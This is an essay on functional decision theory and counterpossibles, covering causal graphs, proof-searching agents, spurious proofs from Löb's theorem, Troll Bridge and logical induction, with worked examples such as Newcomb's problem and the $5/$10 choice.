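Unlike vacuists, Baron and colleagues want some counterpossibles to be false. One is that if 12 had 5 and 7 as extra factors, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. They want this to be false because the extra factors would only make a 12-year cycle worse. Another is that if 13 had 19 and 23 as factors, the cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. They want this to be false because ecological limits rule out predators with such long cycles. Their procedure gives both verdicts, but they chose what to keep fixed with those verdicts in mind, so this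 shows only that surgery *can* separate true counterpossibles from false ones.

Baron and colleagues' honeybee example is closer to FDT. Hexagons divide a surface into equal cells with the least total length of wall, and evolution favors bees that store the most honey with the least wax. Together, these facts explain why honeycombs are hexagonal. If one sets the fact about hexagons to false, the bees no longer build hexagonal cells. Baron and colleagues observe that the bees and the cicadas face the same kind of problem, maximizing or minimizing some quantity within a limit. They suggest altering the mathematics of such problems in general, which would change the honeycombs and the cicadas' life cycles together.

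Bees and cicadas, like calculators in Paris and Tokyo, don't influence each other. So anyone who accepts that one piece of mathematics helps explain both should find it hard to object, in principle, to a graph where one function's output affects both an agent's act and a prediction of it. But a CDT agent can accept the explanation and deny that it should guide her choice, because she wants to know what her act would bring about, and an explanation of why the prediction matched it may not tell her that.

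FDT also needs arrows between mathematical facts, because a predictor may run a different function that only approximates the agent's. In *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020) extend their method to cases where one mathematical fact explains another. But having a way to model such connections doesn't determine which ones to include.

### Where the graph comes from

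*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Intervening on the first program's policy could mean tampering with the compiled code on its machine, which changes only that program's decision. It could also mean changing an abstract "logical" variable, which changes the twin's decision as well. The paper calls a model of the second kind logical-causal and distinguishes it from Pearl's physical kind.

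An engineer could tamper with the code and see what happened, but nobody can change the logical variable. Baron and colleagues answer a similar worry by saying that nobody can change the past either, yet people sensibly ask what would have followed if it had been different. This is a fair defence of asking the question, but it helps less with answering it, because people learn what would have followed from a different past by watching similar events turn out differently. Somebody could type thousands of sums into the two calculators and find that the displays always agree. That would be excellent evidence that both machines add, but no test would change the answer to 6288 + 1048, only which sum the machines were given. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether anyone can construct the graph satisfactorily within Pearl's framework.

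Mistakes in the graph can lower an agent's payoff. To formalise updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that also evaluates the output of an algorithm, Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If the graph has one node for the algorithm and arrows from it to both players, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. If the graph omits that the opponent runs the same algorithm, it gives the opponent some fixed probability *p* of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so both programs defect and get 1 each.

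A list of exact copies wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Against this opponent, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. But an agent whose graph connects her only to exact copies would treat the opponent's choice as fixed and defect. Even exact copies may be hard to spot if somebody has written the algorithm in another programming language or disguised it. And once the agent changes her own algorithm's node, she needs a rule for which other algorithms change with it, including those that never refer to hers. (How good a likeness has to be before it counts is a further question.)

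*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a case where the missing copy costs much more. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent that trades on the stock market. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent can modify itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict whether it will.

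If the agent's graph connects its algorithm to the researcher's copy, the agent modifies itself, because it expects the copy to do the same. The researcher then sees that he won't get any money and doesn't release the virus. If the graph leaves the copy out, the researcher's prediction seems fixed. An agent that expects the copy not to modify itself then expects the virus whatever it does, and it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. It refuses the modification and, according to the paper, might pay as much as $49 million to avoid it. The paper presents this as a failure of CDT, but an FDT agent with the same gap in its graph would make the same mistake.

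Adding detail to the graph can also break the connections that FDT needs. If arrows lead to each display from the column-by-column sums inside the calculator, those sums alone fix the display, so setting 6288 + 1048 to 7337 leaves both displays at 7336. Tump complains that after Baron and colleagues alter the numbers, linking the "if" part of their conditional to the "then" part becomes problematic. A similar complaint applies here. The calculators depended on the sum because they add, and adding 6288 and 1048 doesn't give 7337.

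Soares and Fallenstein accept that the graph has to be coarse enough to show the agent's algorithm as one node. To get FDT's answer, the agent has to draw the predictor's simulation of her just as coarsely, even when she knows enough to draw every step.

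## Reasoning only from what can be proved

An agent that relies on a graph depends on whoever drew it, and a missing arrow can lead the agent to a very bad decision. If the agent had the complete program of its surroundings, it might not need the graph, because anything the graph could show about its situation would already follow from the program. The agent could instead look for proofs of what follows from each of its possible outputs.

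### An agent that searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in a 2010 blog post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The world is a program that computes a payoff, partly by running a second program, the agent, which outputs an act. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent has the world's source code and its own. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent outputs *a*, the payoff is *u*". It then outputs the act from the proved statement with the largest *u*.

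In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the world program runs the agent once to determine whether box B is filled, and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. Two theorems follow from the world program alone. If the agent outputs "take one", the payoff is $1,000,000, and if it outputs "take both", the payoff is $1,000. So the agent takes one box, and nobody has to specify separately that the prediction depends on its decision.

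These theorems are material conditionals, which are false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. A conditional with a false "if" part is therefore always true. The agent outputs only one act, so the theorems about its other options all have false "if" parts, which raises the question of why the agent doesn't prove nonsense about those options.

Slepnev answers that by acting on a theorem, the agent makes the theorem's "if" part true. Suppose the agent could derive a contradiction from "the agent outputs 'take both'". By explosion, it could then prove that taking both boxes pays any amount it considers, so it would take both. But the contradiction would also prove that the agent doesn't take both boxes, which would be false. So if arithmetic proves only truths, the agent never finds such a contradiction, or at least not one short enough to use before its search ends.

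This seemed to make a theory of impossible worlds unnecessary. The agent uses standard logic, does not rank worlds, and never finds a contradiction in its suppositions, even though all but one of them are impossible. Slepnev hoped that such results might "remove the need for separate theories of counterfactual reasoning".

Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent doesn't have to find its copies, because a proof about the world program implicitly accounts for them. Their version of the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and outputs the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, it starts with 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Neither act provably leads to 3, because the twin does whatever the agent does. The agent then moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads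 to 2, and cooperates.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* applies the same procedure to the researcher who threatens to release a virus. The best outcome is to lose nothing. Paying doesn't provably lead to that outcome, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus. The agent refuses to pay because refusing provably leads to losing nothing.

### The choice between $5 and $10

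A proof-searching agent can fail at a much easier problem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, and *Embedded Agency* illustrates it with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The world program pays whatever the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the payoff is *x*, and if it outputs 10, the payoff is *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise it takes the $10.

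One would expect it to find no such proof. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it finds one and takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also describe programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. ("Arithmetic" means Peano arithmetic from here on.) Löb's theorem is that if arithmetic proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then arithmetic proves *P*. With □*P* for "*P* is provable", it is

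□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only when it also proves *P*. This is odd, because the implication seems like something arithmetic should prove for every statement. Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose arithmetic proves the implication for some *P*, and add "not *P*" as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that arithmetic has no proof of *P*. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because any contradiction that followed from "not *P*" would give a proof of *P* in arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so arithmetic proves *P*.

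Now let *P* be the statement "if the agent outputs 5, the payoff is 5, and if it outputs 10, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, it outputs 5.
3. The world program pays 5, so "if the agent outputs 5, the payoff is 5" is true.
4. The agent has output 5, so it doesn't output 10. "If it outputs 10, the payoff is 0" has a false "if" part and is therefore true.
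5. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only logic and the two programs, so arithmetic proves line 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves *P*.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(Because the agent's search has a limit, a strict version of the argument needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

Every line is valid, and *P* is true. The agent outputs 5 and gets 5. The conditional "if it outputs 10, the payoff is 0" is true only because the agent never outputs 10. It is also true, and much easier to prove, that if the agent outputs 10, the payoff is 10. The two conditionals are consistent, and together they imply that the agent doesn't output 10.

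*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because of a conditional that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Thinking for longer won't help, since the agent has made no logical mistake that it could discover.

Checking whether the agent's conditionals are true does not help either. A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a world where act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. An agent that relies on "if I do act 1, the payoff is 1" and "if I do act 2, the payoff is 5" does act 2, and both statements turn out to be true. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this can be used to manipulate an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and does whatever act the proof shows to be best. A malicious helper can supply a spurious proof that makes the agent choose badly, without telling it anything false.

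The agent in *Embedded Agency* may seem contrived, because it takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that leads it to do otherwise. A fairer agent would search for proofs from shortest to longest and take whichever act looks better according to the first one it finds. It would take the $10, since the ordinary proofs are very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world gets more complicated. If someone rewrote the world program in a roundabout way with the same payoffs, the ordinary proofs would get longer and the agent might find a spurious one first.

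Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the problem to what the agent knows about its own search. To go from "a proof exists" to "the agent will act on that proof", arithmetic has to establish that the agent wouldn't find a different proof earlier. He studied an agent that considers the possible payoffs of each act in a fixed order and records the first one that arithmetic proves. His theorem predicts its choice from the actual payoffs and the payoff it considers first for each act. With the two bills, and with ties going to the $10, it gives these results:

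| First payoff considered for taking $5 | First payoff considered for taking $10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 5 | 10 | $10 |

If arithmetic proved that the agent in the top row doesn't take the $10, it would also prove "if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is 0". The agent considers that statement before any other about the $10, so it would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and it wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic does prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. All three agents have the same information about the bills, and the order in which they consider statements has nothing to do with the money.

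### Doing whatever one proves one will not do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair, which Slepnev set out in 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent follows three steps:

1. If arithmetic proves that the agent will not output some act, output that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, find for each act a payoff *u* such that arithmetic proves "if the agent outputs this act, the payoff is *u*".
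3. Output the act with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls step 1 "playing chicken with the universe". The step never takes effect if arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true. If there were a proof that the agent won't take both boxes, step 1 would make the agent take both, and the proof's conclusion would be false. Sound arithmetic therefore contains no proof that the agent will reject any particular option.

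The rule breaks the argument about the bills at line 5. If *P* were provable, arithmetic would prove both "if the agent outputs 10, the payoff is 0" and "if it outputs 10, the payoff is 10", and therefore that the agent doesn't output 10. By step 1, the agent would then output 10 and receive 10, making *P* false. So "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" no longer follows from the programs, and Löb's theorem can't be applied.

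In Newcomb's problem, the rule ensures that each act has only one provable payoff. If arithmetic proved both that taking one box pays $42 and that it pays $1,000,000, it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, which sound arithmetic can't do. The provable payoffs are therefore $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, so the agent takes one.

Someone outside the problem who assumes that arithmetic is sound can follow this reasoning and predict the agent's choice. The agent can't prove the same prediction from its own axioms, even though its choice is already fixed and it has its full source code. If there were a proof in arithmetic that it takes one box, there would also be a proof that it doesn't take both, and step 1 would then make it take both.

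Step 1 also requires more than any computer can do. To get past it, the agent has to know that a certain proof doesn't exist at any length, and checking longer and longer proofs never establishes that. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will eventually stop. A program that searches for a proof stops exactly when there is one, so the agent can use the oracle to find out what is provable. Soares and Fallenstein find the oracle forgivable in a definition of the best choice, which doesn't have to run on a computer.

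Slepnev later removed the oracle in *A model of UDT without proof limits*. The agent finds a proof about the payoff of each act and notes the length *L* of the longest. It then searches for proofs that it won't take some act, up to a much greater length such as 10<sup>*L*</sup>. If *L* were 1,000 symbols, the second search would have to cover proofs of up to 10<sup>1000</sup> symbols, so this is hardly more practical. But the agent is now an ordinary program that stops, and arithmetic can prove what it outputs by following its run step by step, though that proof is too long for the agent to find before it acts.

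Benson-Tilsen shows that something like the rule is unavoidable for agents of the kind he studied. The only order of questions that guarantees the best act, whatever the payoffs, considers the highest possible payoff first for every act. An agent using this order would credit any act it had refuted with the highest possible payoff, and so would be drawn to such acts, much as step 1 requires. He is unhappy with this result because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that it would keep the rule if it could edit its program. The rule also makes false axioms dangerous. If a programmer added one from which the agent could prove that it would never do some disastrous thing, the rule would make it do that thing.

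### Judging a program that has already decided

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure already considers the best outcome first, so it doesn't need a separate rule when the agent applies it to itself. If arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take some act, it would also prove the statement "if the agent takes this act, the best outcome follows." The agent would then output either that act or another for which the same kind of statement is provable. If arithmetic is sound, the agent can't output the act it provably doesn't take. Any other act it outputs really does lead to the best outcome, because the statement proved about that act is true and the agent takes the act.

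The procedure fails when it is used to identify the best act for a different program from that program's description. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in an environment where the payoff is 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". It is easy to prove in arithmetic that this program doesn't output "Med", and it follows that if the program outputs "Med", the payoff is 3. If the procedure considers "Med" before "High", it reports that "Med" is the program's best act.

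*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent, and how complex a program has to be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose "High". The question matters even if nobody needs advice for a rock, because people often ask what a real agent would have got if she had chosen differently, usually when they already know what she chose. Anyone who can prove that she took one box can also prove, for any amount, that if she took both, she got that amount. Slepnev concedes in his 2010 post that his method explains only an agent's conditionals about itself.

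This restriction is serious because observers, as well as deliberating agents, should be able to use a theory of rational choice to judge which act was right. A graph avoids the restriction because it also works for someone who already knows what the agent chose.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that it is "not obvious" that logical implication is the right way to formalise counterpossibles. They ask which laws of logic an algorithm would violate if its output were different from its actual output, and how the violation would affect other algorithms, but they aren't sure that these questions are meaningful.

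### Troll Bridge

An agent that can't refute any of its options can still lack sensible conditionals about them. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* contains a mathematical example that other writers present as a story about a troll. An agent can stay, which is worth 5, or cross a bridge. Crossing is worth 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is inconsistent, because then a troll blows up the bridge. The agent crosses if arithmetic proves that crossing is worth 10, and otherwise it stays.

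Hardly anyone doubts that arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge should be safe. Yet arithmetic proves that if the agent crosses, the payoff is 0. Slightly simplified, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent crosses. According to its program, it does this only if arithmetic proves that crossing is worth 10.
2. If that proof exists, one can check it, follow the agent's program, and so prove that the agent crosses. Arithmetic therefore proves that it crosses.
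3. Arithmetic now proves that the payoff is 10. The payoff is 10 only if arithmetic is consistent, so arithmetic proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, arithmetic is inconsistent.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is 0.

The agent stays where it is and gets 5.

This differs from the spurious proof about the $10 because arithmetic doesn't prove that the agent won't cross. Arithmetic can't rule out its own inconsistency, and if it were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that crossing is worth 10. The agent would then cross and be blown up. A rule that makes the agent cross if it proves that it won't therefore doesn't apply here, and adding it wouldn't change the result. If the agent ever crossed because of that rule, arithmetic would prove both that it crosses and that it doesn't, so crossing would still imply that arithmetic is inconsistent.

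An agent that acts only on proofs can reasonably stay off a bridge it can't prove safe. But it is strange for the agent to be certain that crossing would be a disaster, since stepping onto a bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent. According to the post, the proof runs "causally backwards", from the act to whatever must have led the agent to choose it. An intervention on a graph prevents this by deleting the arrows that lead into the act. An agent that searches for proofs doesn't delete these arrows, so it treats its own crossing as evidence about arithmetic, much as a follower of EDT treats paying a blackmailer as evidence about termites.

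The post challenges a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant, which suggests using proof length to tell genuine counterfactual consequences from spurious ones. If a short proof shows that "the agent crosses" implies a certain payoff, and only a very long proof shows that it excludes that payoff, we should trust the short proof. But this gives the wrong answer if the agent searches only for proofs up to some length *n*. The proof that crossing is worth 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, while any proof that crossing is worth 10 must be longer than *n*. The sensible conclusion, that crossing is worth 10, is eventually provable in arithmetic, but its only proof is also spurious, because it works by running the agent, finding that it stays, and applying explosion to the assumption that it crosses.

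*Embedded Agency* also gives reasons to doubt that uncertainty would solve these problems. An agent that is only 95% sure it is choosing between the two bills can still use the same spurious proof when it reasons about the case where it is. The agent could instead try every act occasionally, at unpredictable times, and learn what happens, but an act can have different results when it is a policy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft might not count against her, but a policy of stealing would lose her the job, so her experience of random thefts would mislead her about the policy.

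People easily take the $10, even when they know in advance that they will. Someone who knows this about herself might think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This prediction is absurd but harmless, because it concerns the worse option. A formal agent can reach an equally absurd prediction about the $10 and have no way to correct it. *Embedded Agency* concludes that people do something here that nobody yet understands.

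### What the agent must not know

Like an agent with a graph, an agent that searches for proofs can keep both explosion and the whole of arithmetic. Its false suppositions still imply a contradiction, but this is harmless because the agent can't derive the contradiction, or can't derive it in time. The agent can compare its options coherently because it doesn't know which one it will choose, and the rule of taking any action it proves it won't take keeps it from finding out. This explains how an agent can deliberate using ordinary logic, but not what would be true if the function had a different output. Troll Bridge shows that the agent can be wrong about that even when it hasn't refuted any action.

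The agent also can't stay ignorant in this way about most false mathematics. It can soon disprove "6288 + 1048 = 7337" using the rules of addition, and it can then prove anything at all about what the calculator in Tokyo would show if the sum were 7337. It can't prevent this by promising to make the sum 7337 if it ever proves that it isn't, because the sum is not one of its outputs. So the method works for the agent's own function but not for the two calculators.

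Even when the agent reasons about its own function, it needs a proof about what the predictor did. This is easy if the predictor used a perfect copy of the agent, but if the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent may be unable to prove anything about box B. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that their procedure fails when chance is involved. An agent facing such a predictor has to weigh probabilities under the supposition that it makes each choice, and if it knows what it will choose, the supposition that it chooses otherwise has a probability of zero.

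## Giving probabilities to mathematical falsehoods

An agent who can't prove anything about box B could still assign probabilities to claims about it. Until she has decided, she is unsure what her function outputs, much as a mathematician is unsure about an unproved conjecture. If mathematicians have a sound way to weigh what would follow from the conjecture being false, perhaps she can weigh her options in the same way, without a theory of impossible suppositions.

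### Wondering and supposing

Suppose someone adds 6288 and 1048 on paper, writes 7336, and worries that she made a mistake. She might think, "If the sum is 7337, I got the last column wrong." Later she checks her work and becomes certain of 7336. If she now supposes that the sum had been 7337, she might think, "Then I would have written 7337, because I added correctly." She at first holds her written answer fixed and questions her competence, but after checking, she holds her competence fixed and changes the answer.

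FDT needs the second kind of thought, since its two calculators still work and their displays change with the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same distinction in ordinary cases, such as that of an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Someone who learns that she took the $1 should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she *had* taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer.

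Yudkowsky and Soares don't address this distinction in their argument from unproved conjectures. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Nobody has proved it, so mathematicians who ask what follows if there is a last pair of twin primes don't have to set aside anything they know. Their success shows that one can reason sensibly from a statement that is in fact contradictory, but not that one can still do so after learning that it is contradictory.

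Fermat's last theorem, the other example, is a better test because Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Kenneth Ribet had shown in 1986 that any counterexample to the theorem would produce an elliptic curve without a property called modularity. Wiles then showed that every curve of the relevant kind has this property, so there are no counterexamples. Someone who now says that elliptic curves would have been different if the theorem were false is keeping Ribet's half of the argument and dropping Wiles's. She could instead have kept Wiles's half and dropped Ribet's, so her choice needs an explanation. A plausible one is that she is remembering how things stood in 1986, when mathematicians had Ribet's half but not Wiles's. If so, she is describing an earlier uncertainty rather than supposing something she knows to be false.

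### Being unsure of what logic settles

Under the usual laws of probability, an agent who is certain of a set of axioms must also give a probability of 1 to every theorem that follows from them, because if *A* entails *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the bet could win.

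The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same year that the theory should start from what a person actually knows. On his account, something is possible for her unless she knows it is false. She may know *p*, and know that if *p* then *q*, and still not know *q* because she has never drawn the inference. She can therefore give a mathematical falsehood a positive probability without error until she discovers that it is false.

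In a 1983 paper, Daniel Garber kept more of the usual laws. He wanted to explain how an old observation can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain. In 1915 they learned from Einstein that general relativity entails this drift. Garber therefore treats "*T* entails *E*", where *T* is the theory and *E* the observation, as a simple statement with its own probability. He requires anyone who is certain of both *T* and "*T* entails *E*" to be certain of *E* as well. His reasoner still has to know the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but she can be unsure about everything else that logic settles.

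Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, assigns probabilities to a limited set of sentences. These probabilities have to respect only the logical connections that the reasoner can establish with her resources. Accounts like this allow doubt about mathematics but give little guidance on how large the doubt should be.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language such as that of Peano arithmetic, including the twin prime conjecture, and revises these probabilities day by day. The algorithm can be pictured as a stock market in which each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. As trading goes on, a separate process outputs one theorem after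 another. The traders are computer programs, each with a fast procedure for deciding what to buy and sell. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader that risks only a limited amount can win an unlimited amount.

For example, suppose shares in "the *n*th digit of π is 7" kept selling for 30 cents as *n* grew. If the digits behave as though they were random, only a tenth of the shares pay out, and a trader who sold them at that price would gain 20 cents a share on average. To stop her gains from growing without limit, the algorithm has to bring the price down towards 10 cents. It can do this long before it could calculate the digits. If a fast method existed for predicting the digits, some trader would use it, and the prices would come to reflect its predictions.

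The same goes for the outputs of programs that take a long time to run, and this is the part that matters for FDT. A decision function and a predictor's model of it are both programs. If two slow programs have given the same answer in about 80% of cases, with no pattern that a fast trader could exploit, the prices will come to reflect an 80% chance of agreement in the next case. Nobody has to decide whether the two programs are "the same". An agent who relies on a graph needs someone to draw in each imperfect copy, and an agent who relies on proofs can do nothing with an 80% copy at all. (The guarantees that Garrabrant and colleagues prove concern the long run, however, and their algorithm is far too slow to use. They don't promise that the price of any particular sentence will be good by any particular day.)

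### Testing a number for primality

A test for prime numbers shows on a small scale how these probabilities work, and why they can look like counterpossibles. To test an odd number *n*, one halves *n* − 1 until the result is an odd number, *d*. One then picks a random number smaller than *n*, called the base, raises it to the power *d*, and finds the remainder on dividing by *n*. If the remainder is 1 or *n* − 1, *n* passes the round. Otherwise one squares the remainder and divides by *n* again to get a new remainder, doing this at most *k* − 1 times, where *k* is the number of halvings. If any of these new remainders is *n* − 1, *n* passes.

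For 13, halving 12 twice gives 3. With 2 as the base, 2³ is 8, and 8² is 64, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 13, so 13 passes. For 21, halving 20 twice gives 5. Dividing 2⁵ by 21 leaves a remainder of 11, and dividing 11² by 21 leaves 16. Neither remainder is 20, so 21 fails, which proves that it is composite without revealing that it is 3 × 7.

Every prime passes with every base. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that an odd composite passes with at most a quarter of them, so it passes ten rounds with a probability of at most (1/4)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576. This isn't yet the probability that a number which has passed is composite, because that also depends on how common primes are. Near 10<sup>12</sup>, about 1 number in 27.6 is prime, and so about 1 odd number in 13.8. Out of a million random odd numbers of that size, one would expect:

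| | Prime | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers drawn | 72,400 | 927,600 |
| Numbers that pass ten rounds | 72,400 | at most 0.9 |

If a random odd number of this size passes, the probability that it is composite is therefore at most

(0.9276 × 4<sup>−10</sup>) / (0.9276 × 4<sup>−10</sup> + 0.0724 × 1)

which is about 1 in 82,000.

Suppose the number was 1,000,000,000,039, which is prime and so could not have been composite. The calculation still uses the probability that it would pass *if it were composite*, which sounds like a counterpossible. Gaifman shows how a Bayesian can make sense of such tests, and the calculation is harmless because the figure of 4<sup>−10</sup> comes from a theorem about all odd composites, together with the random choice of bases. The person running the test doesn't know whether her number is composite. She never has to imagine a world where 1,000,000,000,039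 is composite, or work out what its factors would be and how the neighbouring numbers would change.

She could then divide it by all 78,498 primes below a million. If none of them divides it, she knows that it is prime, and the earlier test result no longer matters to her. But she might still say, "If it had been composite, it would almost certainly have failed." This is now a real counterpossible, and it seems true. It even gives her a reason to trust the test next time. The fact that composites almost always fail the test still supports it.

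A follower of FDT would like to make a similar claim about Newcomb's problem: "If my function had output 'take both', the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it." Their evidence would be that the predictor is almost always right about people whose functions output "take both". The parallel is decent and may be the best explanation of why the claim comes to mind so easily. But a predictor who looked only at some inherited trait could have the same record, and FDT is supposed to treat that predictor differently.

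### Before and after the agent knows

While the agent is unsure of her output, she can find the probability that box B is full given that she takes both boxes by an ordinary division. She divides the probability that her function outputs "take both" *and* the box is full by the probability that it outputs "take both". With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, this gives:

| Probability that her function outputs "take both" | "Take both" and box full | "Take both" and box empty | Box full, given "take both" |
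|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 ÷ 0 |

In the first two rows, she gets $11,000 for taking both boxes, the figure FDT requires. These rows also avoid vacuism's problem, because the probabilities of a full and an empty box add up to 100%.

The method gives no answer in the last row. Once she knows that her function outputs "take one", the alternative has a probability of zero, so the calculation would require dividing by zero. An intervention on a graph would still give an answer.

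Evidential decision theory (EDT) already has this problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a serious fault. Their formula for EDT leaves out any act with a probability of zero, so an agent who is certain that she will take $1 rather than $100 can't consider the $100, and takes the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn (1977) with the general point that one can make such an agent do anything by giving her extreme enough beliefs about what she will do.

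The problem remains even if the agent gives taking the $100 a small positive probability because a cosmic ray might strike her brain and change her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which the agent almost always takes the $1, and takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has made her do so. She would then need a hospital check-up that costs $1,000, so taking the $100 would leave her $900 poorer. She therefore takes the $1, which keeps her belief about when she takes the $100 true, so nothing corrects it, as with a spurious proof. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* concludes that division by zero was not the main problem. Even when the probability of an act is positive, it reflects whatever could make the agent take the act, which may have nothing to do with how good the act is.

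The same thing can happen with mathematics. If an agent is 99.999% sure that her function outputs "take one" and supposes that it outputs "take both", she might reasonably conclude that she misread her program or that her memory is failing, just as the person with the sum on paper doubted her last column. Logical induction has a related difficulty. The price of a refuted sentence may fall towards zero without reaching it, so probabilities conditional on that sentence can still be calculated. But each is a ratio between the prices of two nearly worthless shares, and traders have little to gain by correcting it.

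Some probability theorists, following Karl Popper, take conditional probability as basic rather than defining it by division. This lets them say what is probable given that a dart lands exactly on a certain line, an event that is possible but has a probability of zero. It doesn't help with contradictions, because in Popper's system everything has a probability of 1 given a contradiction. Box B is then both certainly full and certainly empty, which is a probabilistic version of vacuism.

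She could also do what people may be doing with Fermat's last theorem, and judge the alternative by what she believed before she knew her output. This at least gives her a probability. But how much she knew has changed over time. As a child she didn't know what a predictor was, and a minute ago she may have been almost certain of her choice, so that only a brain injury would have explained a different one. She needs a reason to prefer one of these earlier states, other than that it leads to the conclusion that the box would be empty.

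### The gene that goes with taking both boxes

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that the whole approach gives up what was distinctive about FDT. Suppose the agent compares the money she would expect if she learned that her algorithm was disposed to take one box with the money she would expect if she learned that it was disposed to take both. According to the post, this is just "updateless" EDT, which chooses the act that would have been the best news at the start of time, before the agent had observed anything.

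The post's example is a gene that correlates strongly with taking both boxes. The predictor looks only at whether the agent has the gene, which her choice does not affect, and box B is full if she lacks it. Suppose half of all people carry the gene, 99% of carriers take both boxes, and 99% of everyone else takes one. Learning that her function outputs "take one" would make the agent 99% confident that she lacks the gene. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, as in Newcomb's problem, so she takes one. But FDT is supposed to recommend taking both here, as it does when the predictor looks only at eye colour. If she sets the output without changing her probability of having the gene, the chance of a full box stays at 50%, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000.

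The problem remains even if she learns exactly which function she computes. The gene is then no further evidence about what that function is, but she still doesn't know what it outputs. Carriers tend to have functions that output "take both", so finding out that hers does would be evidence that she is a carrier. The correlation disappears only when she knows the output, and by then the other output has a probability of zero.

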